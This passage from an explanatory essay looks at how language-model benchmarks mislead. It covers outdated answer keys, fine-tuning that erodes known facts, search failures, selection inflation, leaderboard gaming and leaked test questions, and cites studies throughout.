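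Old source material can have a similar effect. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and Jiang and colleagues ran the test with and without it. Adding the passage moved GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap from +4.4 points to −14.9, and Ministral-8B's from +4.9 to −15.8. Both models leaned towards the present facts without the old passages and towards the key with them. Llama-2-7B, which already leaned towards the key, hardly changed.

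The drift scores depend on the accuracy of the search program. Reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers accurate. When the program returns a wrong answer, it usually disagrees with a correct key and makes that key look outdated. If 30% of keys were truly outdated and the program got a tenth of the other answers wrong, the drift score would be about 37%. The program could also stop searching once it had a reasonable answer, even if that answer wasn't the most recent, which makes the rule poorly suited to a study of outdated facts.

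A different error lowers the scores, because the model that picked out time-sensitive questions also selected some whose keys can't go out of date. In a check of 150 questions, it found all the time-sensitive ones, but about one in six of the questions it selected weren't time-sensitive, and its overall accuracy was 90%.

The study is also limited because it tested no large models and none trained to reason at length. Seven of the eight were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o-mini. Among Qwen models released together, the larger ones leaned more towards present facts. Today's leading models would probably lose more points to outdated answer keys, especially with web search, but the study's misleading rates are not reliable estimates for them.

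### When tuning to an old key lowers accuracy

So far the key has only misjudged models. Tuning can go further and teach a model the outdated answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 30 of them with outdated keys, and a developer tunes a model to match the key (the figures are invented):

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 70 unchanged questions | 42 | 49 |
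| Current answers on the 30 changed questions | 18 | 3 |
| Old answers on the 30 changed questions | 6 | 24 |
| Score against the key | 48 | 73 |
| True accuracy | 60 | 52 |

The score rises by 25 points while true accuracy falls by 8. The model has learned to answer seven more of the unchanged questions correctly, but it has also replaced 15 current answers with false ones, and each replacement that matches the outdated key raises the score.

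Write d for the share of questions with outdated keys. Let g be the gain rate on unchanged questions, here 7/70 or 10%, and l the loss rate on changed ones, here 15/30 or 50%. The change in true accuracy is

(1 − d)g − dl

which is negative when

d > g/(g + l)

In the example, the limit is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The benchmark has 30% of its keys outdated, which is well above that limit. If 10% had been outdated and the two rates were the same, tuning would have raised true accuracy by four percentage points.

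If all 100 questions are counted as time-sensitive, the misleading rate drops from 18% to 3% because the model has stopped giving current answers that were marked wrong under the key. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the benchmark has become fairer. The alignment gap, which goes from +12 to −21, shows the problem more clearly.

The condition also shows why ageing alone often won't make a model worse. In TruthfulQA, 7.2% of keys are outdated, so the loss rate would have to be about 13 times the gain rate for the model to get worse overall. In TriviaQA, where 0.8% are outdated, it would have to be about 120 times the gain rate. Tuning on a benchmark like TriviaQA can still inflate the score and teach the model a few false answers, but a modest gain on the other questions will usually outweigh them.

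The more current answers a model gives before tuning, the more it can lose. Among TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions with outdated keys, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to about 63% and Llama-3-8B to 22%, so GPT-4o-mini's loss rate could be almost three times as high. Even if tuning eliminated all those current answers, GPT-4o-mini would lose 4.5 points over the whole benchmark, which a gain of about five points on the questions with sound keys would offset.

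The gain doesn't last, however. Once a model answers nearly all the unchanged questions correctly, g approaches zero, and so does the share of outdated keys needed to make the model worse. Further tuning can then do harm even if only 1% of the keys are outdated. By Wahi's step-by-step test, this is over-optimisation even if the model is still better than it was at the start.

For users, d should be the share of the questions they ask whose answers have changed, which could be much higher than the share in a quiz collection. Tuning against a benchmark with few outdated answers could then do more harm than we would measure on the benchmark's own questions, but only if tuning also affects answers to other questions.

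### Has anyone tuned a model on an old key?

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment. The researchers used Wikipedia tables to build a set of 20,148 questions, such as which team holds the UEFA Europa League title. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The training data for Meta's Llama 2 contained little or nothing from after September 2022, its knowledge cutoff, but the model's answers best matched the facts of 2019.

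Zhao and colleagues trained copies of the 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions with the answers for a single year. They then tested the copies on 9,000 questions from other Wikipedia pages, without mentioning a year. The F1 scores below measure how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer.

| Llama 2 70B | Against 2021 answers | Against 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 19.8 | 17.2 |
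| Tuned on 2021 answers | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Tuned on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 |

If 2022 is the present, the 2021 answers are an answer key one year out of date. Tuning to it raised the score by 9.4 points and accuracy on present facts by 3.6 points. This is score inflation without a fall in accuracy, like Copy A in the first section. Accuracy on present facts probably rose because the untuned model's answers were even older, so tuning it to answer as of 2021 made them more current. Some answers also stayed the same from 2021 to 2022.

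An outdated answer key can lead to choosing the wrong model. The copy tuned on 2021 answers scores 5.5 points higher than the other tuned copy when graded against the 2021 key, but 7.1 points lower when graded against the 2022 facts.

The model had learned which period to answer from rather than simply memorising facts, since the gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions. Old keys are therefore more worrying than their error counts suggest, because a few thousand dated answers can change the period a model defaults to on questions outside the benchmark. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on Natural Questions instead, its answers shifted towards 2017. They suspect that the dataset contains a lot of information from around then. Natural Questions also supplied the rewards in the KARL experiments on abstention.

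In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) added a constant, such as 200, to all the years in the data used to fine-tune a small open model, OLMo2-1B. When they asked the model for the current year, its answer was shifted by almost exactly the same amount. This shows that the dates in a fairly late stage of training can reset the year a model treats as current, though they did not measure whether its answers about the world also changed.

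*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) tested systems trained on Natural Questions, whose answers date from about 2018, against the facts of February 2021. A model that answered from memory got 28.8% of questions right when the answer hadn't changed, but only 5.3% when it had. A second system looked up passages in Wikipedia first. Replacing its 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a 2021 copy raised its accuracy on questions with changed answers only from 7.2% to 11.5%, and further training on newer answers raised it to 17.2%. But Zhang and Choi didn't measure the systems before their original training, so the low scores could reflect facts that the systems never learned.

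Outdated keys also occur in reinforcement learning. *SearchGym* (2026) reports an audit of the training data for Search-R1, a method that trains models to use a search engine. Time sensitivity was the most common fault and affected 12.75% of the data, whose answers date from before 2019. One question asks for the rank of India's economy, and the key lists "seventh" as the correct answer. Training therefore penalises a model for finding and reporting the current rank, and rewards it for ignoring its search results and repeating the old one. By the condition above, a 12.75% share would lower true accuracy only if the loss rate were nearly seven times the gain rate. *SearchGym* links the faulty data to unstable training, but the audit doesn't separate the effect of outdated answers from that of ambiguous or plainly wrong ones.

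There appears to be no published experiment in which a model that knows the current facts becomes less accurate on them after tuning on an older key. The case for such a fall combines two separate findings, that keys go out of date and that tuning moves a model's answers towards the key. The inference is sound if tuning makes the model lose correct answers at a high enough rate, but nobody has measured that rate.

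### Leaving out questions that can change

The simplest repair is to remove time-sensitive questions. SimpleQA excluded them from the start, and researchers also filter older sets. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) removed them from MKQA, a translated set of English questions from Natural Questions. They were training a small classifier to predict whether a model's answer is right, and outdated keys would have mislabelled some of its training examples. They did not need to test whether the model's knowledge was current.

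Removing the outdated questions gets rid of the errors, but a developer who does care whether a model's answers are current also loses the evidence of that. In the invented example, accuracy on the 70 remaining questions would rise from 60% to 70%. That rise is real, but a model that names this year's office-holders would get the same score as one that names those of 2019.

Removal also requires someone to recognise which answers can change. Zhang and Choi point out that you need to know some history to say whether the capital of Kazakhstan has ever changed. In their sample from four datasets, agreement between people about which questions depended on the date was only moderate to good. A trained classifier reached 93.8% accuracy, about as good as a person, which is enough to remove most but not all of the problem.

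### Putting a date in the question

The other repair is to add a date to the question, as in the FACTS question about the US president in 1995. This can make an old answer key usable again, because an answer that was correct in 2019 is still the correct answer for 2019. Tuning a model on the dated question then teaches it a true fact about the past.

A question that names a year is easier in one way, because it tells the model which period to answer from. When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021, although its training data ran to September 2022. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) give this example in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, and they also tested Llama 2 70B on heads of government around the world. Measured against the leaders of 2020, its F1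 score was 43.4 when they asked for the "current" leader and 68.3 when they named the year. For 2010, the scores were 20.0 and 55.6.

Those gaps somewhat overstate the problem, since a model trained on data up to 2022 might correctly name a leader who took office after 2020. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by scoring against answers from 2022. Adding "as of year 2022" to their prompts raised Llama 2 70B's score from 17.2 to 24.4. The model had some of the newer facts but didn't use them unless the prompt gave the year. Its score on a benchmark of dated questions would reflect those facts, but a user who asked without giving a year would still get the old answer.

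Stating today's date in every prompt may not close that gap, because a model can evidently repeat the date and still write as if it were another year. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a model what year it was, using every year from 1900 to 2250. After training with prompts of this kind, the model repeated the year correctly 94.6% of the time. They also had it continue phrases like "In 2015 there" and noted the year at which it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". The switch matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time, and at most 53.3% of the time in nine other models from two newer families.

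Adding a date to a question can also lower accuracy, even when the answer never changes. When Zhang and Choi added dates to such questions, the accuracy of the model that answered from memory fell from 27.2% to 19.5%, and that of the system that looked up passages fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. These were 2021 systems, and newer models may do better, but anyone who compares a dated benchmark with its undated original should check how much of the difference comes from the wording.

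### TDBench

Writing dated questions by hand is slow. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDBench, a system that automates the work. TDBench starts from a temporal database, a table in which every row has a start and an end date. A table of leaders, for example, has columns for country, role, name, start and end.

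TDBench needs questions with well-defined answers, so it uses rules that hold at any one time. For example, a country has at most one president on a given day, so the country and the role determine the name. TDBench then writes a database query with a condition on the dates, using 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one ending before the other starts or containing it. GPT-4o translates the query into English, with 91.5% accuracy in a check, and running the query on the database gives the answer.

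One question produced this way asks for the president of Brazil whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, whose term ended on 1 January 2019. TDBench can also ask who is serving now, by looking for rows with no end date. When someone adds a new president to the table, rerunning the queries updates the answer key. Someone still has to keep the table up to date, but changing one row is much less work than finding every question it affects.

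TDBench also requires the model to give the dates behind its answer, which a second language model compares with the database. Time accuracy is the share of responses with the right dates, with half credit if the question depends on two dates and the model gets one right. A response that correctly names Temer but gives 2018 as the end of his term counts as a correct answer with a wrong date.

On questions about the current state of affairs, eight models averaged 56.9% when scored on the answer alone and 35.2% when the dates also had to be correct. GPT-4o led on answers alone with 73.9%, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B with 64.6%, but Llama beat it 56.7% to 48.8% when dates counted. In the law category, which covers same-sex marriage, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on answers alone, 90.1%, and the lowest when dates counted, 28.6%. These questions probably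 have few possible answers, which makes it easier to be right without knowing the history.

Dated questions show the same gap, even with the relevant database rows in the prompt. On questions with a single correct answer, GPT-4o got 67.8% right, and 43.7% when its dates also had to be correct. For Qwen2-72B, the figures were 63.4% and 57.0%. Kim and colleagues also included questions with no answer, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. One model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001, probably because it matched the date without accounting for the "half a year". GPT-4o handled 62.4% of the no-answer questions correctly, and Mixtral-8x7B handled 7.8%.

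*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) came to a similar conclusion by reversing its questions. It asked who was president in 2005, for example, and then when Bush was president. The results suggest that many correct answers to the first kind of question don't depend on a sound understanding of when the fact was true.

Time accuracy shows whether a model can date an answer correctly more than whether the answer would mislead a user, since a name can be correct even when its date is wrong. The grader's date checks matched manual inspection 91.1% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

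## Can a model be trained on newer facts without losing older ones?

A database like TDBench's can keep an answer key current, but tuning a model on a current key can still make the model worse. Fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) can teach a model facts it hadn't learned and make it lose facts it had. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a controlled experiment.

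To find out what PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, knew, the researchers first put each question to it with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. Asked where Benedict is, for example, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown. A fact was "highly known" if the most likely answer was right with every prompt, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some of them.

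Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on separate questions. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on the separate questions peaked at 43.0% after five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes, the model answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen to 38.8%. If the training set had been a benchmark, this would have been over-optimisation in the strict sense, even though the answer key contained no errors.

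The timing explains the fall. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly, so at the best stopping point it had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing them from the training set made almost no difference at that stage, but after 50 passes the model did clearly better without them. Write K and U for the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The fitted line was

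accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

which explained 86% of the variation. In the half-and-half mix, learning all the unknown facts costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about four points. The damage also reached kinds of question that were absent from training, where the weight on U was −3.0.

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but only because the model doesn't learn the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the training answers the model didn't already know with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions then stayed at 61.8% however long they trained, but the model attempted only 56% to 59% of questions. It therefore answered about 34 to 36 of every 100 questions correctly, compared with 39 to 43 after training on the real answers.

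### Why one fact damages another

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models and looked for the cause. They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on other highly known facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable in a control trained only on known facts and finished at 95.8%, so the drop came from the unknown facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

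A model trained on new facts might lose older ones because it runs out of room, because it picks up a habit of answering whether or not it knows, or because the new facts interfere with similar old ones. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, and by at most four when they had identifiers. Lack of room or a habit of answering should have caused similar losses in both cases, so the result points to interference.

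Names between these extremes caused intermediate damage. The similarity column shows how close the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities before fine-tuning. A similarity of 1 would mean they were identical.

| 10,000 new facts about places with | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
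| Realistic names with two parts scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic names with one part scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory in which all facts share the same storage. Each place has a vector k, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each possible answer y has a vector u(y). Teaching the model that place j has the answer a changes the score of answer y for an old place h by

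η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(j) · k(h)]

where η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the dot measures how far two vectors overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. One such push rarely matters, but thousands can add up until Greece outscores Italy. The account is simplified, and it predicts which facts are most at risk, not how many the model will lose.

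### Which knowledge and which tasks suffer

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, so that they could control which facts a model was trained on. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes, but for one attribute they used people who were absent from its earlier training. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people included in the earlier training. Accuracy fell less on the other attributes and on real-world questions drawn from Wikidata.

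The share of new facts in the training data mattered less than whether a whole category was new. A small number of unknown facts did severe harm if the training set had no known facts of the same kind, and keeping some known ones delayed the damage. Questions about this year's appointments, for example, could easily form a wholly unknown category.

When the unfamiliar people appeared in a reasoning task, accuracy fell most on that task, but it fell more on plain factual questions than on other reasoning tasks. Dang and colleagues traced this to shared wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with similar wording and a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on one with the same meaning and different wording. The trained models' attention also shifted from the person's name to the words around it.

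Shared wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers appeared in the same question format as the realistic names and did little harm. Together, the two studies suggest that a new fact mostly endangers old facts that resemble it in both name and phrasing. This is a problem for time-sensitive questions, since a new prime minister's name appears in the same wording as the names of previous prime ministers.

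### Reducing the damage

The most effective fix in Kaplan and colleagues' tests was self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and continued on the full mixture with a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's answers and the copy's. Held-out accuracy fell about two points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without self-distillation. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. In Gao and colleagues' reward experiments, a KL penalty offered little benefit over early stopping. Here it does offer one, because the model still learns the new facts.

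A developer who wants to change only the style of the answers can use a simpler method and update just the attention layers, which move information between words. Trained this way, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its held-out accuracy was 93.1%. Both fixes also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset. Held-out accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

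Dang and colleagues had some success preserving old knowledge by changing the order of the training data. Known facts made up 20% of the data, and putting them at the end worked much better than shuffling them throughout.

These experiments mostly added facts to a model, whereas an election or a resignation replaces an answer that the model may give confidently. A penalty for departing from old answers could hinder that kind of update. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) came closer to this case in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, that mostly contradicted what it had learned. At the end, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts when they had taught each fact by repeating one statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

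Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by 38 points, while how the earlier fact itself was taught made no clear difference. Among facts the model could no longer answer any question about, a typical one still kept 69% of the probability it had gained in training.

### Training on the new web

Fine-tuning on isolated facts may be an unusually harsh way to update a model. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions written from daily news. Five of the six improved both on events after the cutoff and on events before it.

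The likely reason is that the models were partly training again on old material, since only about 30% to 40% of the page addresses in each new crawl had never appeared in an earlier one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of ways to keep models up to date, describes mixing in older data as a widely used and often effective way to reduce forgetting.

The averages conceal a lot of movement in both directions. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, OLMo2-7B corrected 26.0% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Across all the training settings, the fitted line was

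share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

so each extra correct answer cost about 0.6 of an old one. On that line, a run that corrects fewer than about 6% of answers loses more than it gains.

Some of those losses probably come from guessing rather than forgetting. A model that guessed at random on true-or-false questions before and after training would change 25% of its answers from wrong to right and another 25% from right to wrong, without learning or forgetting anything.

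The gains deserve the same suspicion. Five of the six models also improved on questions about pages published after the training data ended. Those five gained 0.028 on average on an F1 scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.043 across all six models for the main set of events after the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hadn't just memorised news stories, which seems right. But the models can't have learned about these later events from the training data, so a good part of the main gain may also come from something else, such as fresher background knowledge or better handling of the question format.

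### Looking the answer up

Search avoids changing the model's weights. The model receives relevant documents with the question and can read the current answer from them. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared search with fine-tuning on facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. The figures show the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Facts from before 2024 | Newer facts, one date | Newer facts, several dates |
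|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% |
| Simple search | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% |

Simple search did better than fine-tuning on new facts and much worse on old ones. The searchable collection held only facts dated 2024 or later, so a question about the richest person in March 2014 returned facts from the wrong decade. An ordinary search engine would also find older pages, so this problem is probably smaller in practice than in the table. Chronos, Liu and colleagues' own method, prompts the model to recall relevant history and puts it on a timeline with the retrieved facts. With GPT-4o, removing the recall step cut accuracy on old facts from 64.0% to 6.3%. The model still had the old facts but answered from the retrieved documents instead. Unlike damage from fine-tuning, this problem goes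 away when search is off.

Stronger models with real web search still make many mistakes. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on 144 hard questions about changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. To find where the remaining errors came from, they checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then asked each question again with only that evidence, and once more with the other pages added back. In the most common failure, the model had the right page but was misled by another.

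Outdated pages lowered accuracy less than the other misleading pages did. Given only the right evidence, GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%. Mixing in recent pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, lowered it to 55.6%. Adding republished old news and fabricated pages as well lowered it to 43.1%, and hiding the web addresses lowered it further to 34.0%.

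Trusting the newest page would therefore often fail, yet the models relied heavily on such labels. Swapping the web addresses of true and false pages, but not their text, lowered the score by 23.6 points. Asking the model to check every page before answering raised the score from 43.1% to 57.6%, but made a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, considerably worse.

### Deciding whether to search

Search can help only if the model uses it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 on common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it got 38 of 39 right when it did. It neither searched nor answered on almost half of the news questions.

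Part of this apparent self-knowledge was a response to wording. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time when a news question contained a cue such as "2025" or "recent", but 77% to 82% when it didn't. Without a cue, Mistral Small's rate fell from 34% to 2%. "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" contains no such cue, so a model that has learned an older answer may give it without searching. The study is small and its set-up was uneven, because other models were told to search sparingly and GPT-5 mini was not.

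Searching too readily can also make a model worse at declining questions it can't answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, mixed answerable questions with ones that have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from about 54% to 48%, based on the figures for each model. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The fall averaged about two and a half points for the other eight, so search usually helps more than it harms.

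### What a higher score on current facts can mean

A model that scores ten points higher on questions about current office-holders after tuning may simply be better at recalling facts it already had. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on "maybe known" facts instead of "highly known" ones raised accuracy on other "maybe known" facts from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on the rest. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' models gave more current answers after they were tuned to answer as of a particular year. This kind of gain sacrifices the least accuracy on other facts, but it can't give a model knowledge from after its cutoff.

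If the gain comes from search, it will disappear when the developer runs the same questions with search turned off. In that case, the old facts are still in the weights, and the risks are misleading pages and answers to unanswerable questions.

The model may also have memorised the test answers, in which case it can often state a fact but not use it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid. After training on repeated statements, accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher when the grader accepted a restatement of the fact than when it required an answer to the question. After training on varied examples, the gap was only three to four points. A developer can check for the same gap by asking questions that depend on knowing who holds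 the office, and can test a set of older facts to see how many the model has lost. Memorised answers also need replacing after the next election, and each new round of training puts more of the older facts at risk.

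## Does reusing a test spoil it, and do fresh questions repair it?

Questions written after the latest election have a current answer key, and nobody has tuned a model on them yet. The lack of tuning also matters, because reusing a test can inflate scores even if the answer key stays correct. A developer may test many versions of a model and report the luckiest, which causes selection inflation. Test questions and their answers may leak into the training data. Or a developer may train on material that resembles the test but contains none of its questions, which improves the model at that kind of test but not at the wider skill.

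### The luckiest of 100 versions

Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, and each version would get exactly half of all such questions right. Their scores will still differ, because the test is only a sample and some versions will happen to suit it. For true accuracy p and n questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

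Here the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of 100 scores about 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy on average, so the developer would report 54% for a model that is right 50% of the time. The table gives the average inflation for other cases, in percentage points.

| Questions in the test | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
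|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 4,326 (the size of SimpleQA) | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The length of the test matters more than the number of versions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, warns generally that a model chosen for its low test error will have a higher true error, sometimes much higher. This is the harmless kind of noise from Gao and colleagues' formula, since it overstates the model's quality without lowering it.

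Real versions of a model are rarely independent. Two versions saved from the same training run get mostly the same questions right, so a lucky set of questions raises both scores and doesn't help either to stand out. Write A for the share of questions on which two versions are both right or both wrong. At 50% accuracy, and if every pair is equally similar, the inflation shrinks by a factor of

√(2 − 2A)

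Independent versions agree on half the questions, which gives a factor of 1, and the best of 100 scores 4 points too high. If the versions agree on 85% of questions, the factor is 0.55 and the best scores 2.2 points too high. At 95% agreement, it scores only 1.3 points too high.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this agreement for 66 programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark. Pairs agreed 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracy if their mistakes were independent. The programs came from different research groups, so versions of a single model could easily agree more.

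Similarity between versions also makes their ranking more reliable. Suppose two versions have true accuracies of 51% and 49%. If their errors are independent, a test of 1,000 questions ranks them in the wrong order about 19% of the time. If they agree on 85% of the questions, only the other 15% can affect their ranking, and the chance of a wrong order drops to about 5%.

Selection inflation is a bigger problem when some competitors get more attempts than others. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested many variants there and published only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, enough on the Arena's rating scale to win about 57% of comparisons with a previously equal model. A company with weaker models could therefore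 overtake a rival that submitted only one variant.

Some of this gain may be real. If the 20 variants differ in quality, the highest-scoring one is probably better than the average variant as well as luckier. But a customer comparing the two companies on the leaderboard can't tell how much of the lead comes from extra attempts.

### When developers learn from the scores

The calculation so far assumes that the developer built all the versions before seeing any scores. Using the scores to build the next version can inflate the result much faster. Suppose a developer fills in 100 answer sheets at random for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The developer reverses every answer on any sheet that scores below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets. The vote combines the small amount of information that each score provides about the answer key, so the combined sheet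 will score about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best single sheet. It will still score about 50% on new questions.

With k versions and n questions, this kind of inflation grows roughly as √(k/n), while the inflation from picking the single best version grows as √(log k / n). Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent the first kind if the developer can still submit systems and see their scores.

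Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tried a similar attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They built routers, programs that randomly picked one of two existing models to answer each question. They then combined the routers that did well into a final one, which often ranked first even though it added no knowledge to that of the two models.

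| What the leaderboard revealed | Final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on unused ones |
|---|---|
| Only new records for the overall score | 0.8% to 76% of trials, depending on the benchmark |
| Scores on each task, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all of them and better on one | 88.4% to 100% of trials |

The final router never ranked first on the unused questions. One of the four benchmarks, LiveBench, replaces its questions regularly, but 2,048 submissions still produced a false winner there in 88.4% of trials under the more generous feedback. Replacing the questions would remove the false lead, but a developer can attack each new set of questions while it is in use.

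Allouah and Duchi carried out these attacks deliberately, and they do not establish how often ordinary development has the same effect. Few developers would build random routers, but an automated system that rewrites a prompt thousands of times and keeps whatever scores well is arguably more like these attacks than a researcher who tries a few ideas a month.

### Leaked questions

Leakage can be easier to demonstrate than selection inflation, because a model may be able to recite the test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, was the industry's standard coding benchmark until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes the audit behind that decision, in which all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference repair or the exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts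 of both the problem and the answer when given only a task's ID number.

A leaked answer to a factual question is harder to recognise, because a model that has memorised a SimpleQA answer does know a true fact. What the developer loses is a representative sample of everything else. Suppose a model gets 50% of obscure questions right and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score

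0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

and a longer test won't help if the same share of it has leaked. Leakage can also reverse a ranking. A rival with a true accuracy of 55% and no leaked answers would rank below this model, although its answers to users would be true more often.

### Training on questions that resemble the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still get a misleading score. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a rule about capital letters. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports that IFEval has about 540 prompts but only 25 types of instruction. A developer can train a model on those same types using thousands of new prompts.

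*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench to test whether the practice had taught models to follow instructions in general. IFBench has 58 types of instruction, kept separate from the familiar ones. Most models had overfitted to a small set of instruction types and did much worse on new ones.

Another 540 prompts with the same 25 types of instruction would probably not have revealed the problem, because the models had learned those types and not the individual prompts. New questions detect this kind of overfitting only if they include new types of instruction. IFBench may also need replacing eventually. *LIFT* (2026) notes that IFBench's creators also published a training set that uses automatic checks as rewards, although IFBench was still hard for models after training aimed at it.

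Prompt tuning can overfit in a cruder way. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested programs that automatically improve an agent, a system that lets a language model carry out tasks with software tools. Each program first tuned the same agent on 12 hard computing tasks. Wang and colleagues then added 10 new tasks, measured the agent on all 22, and had the program tune it again on the full set. They ran each task twice.

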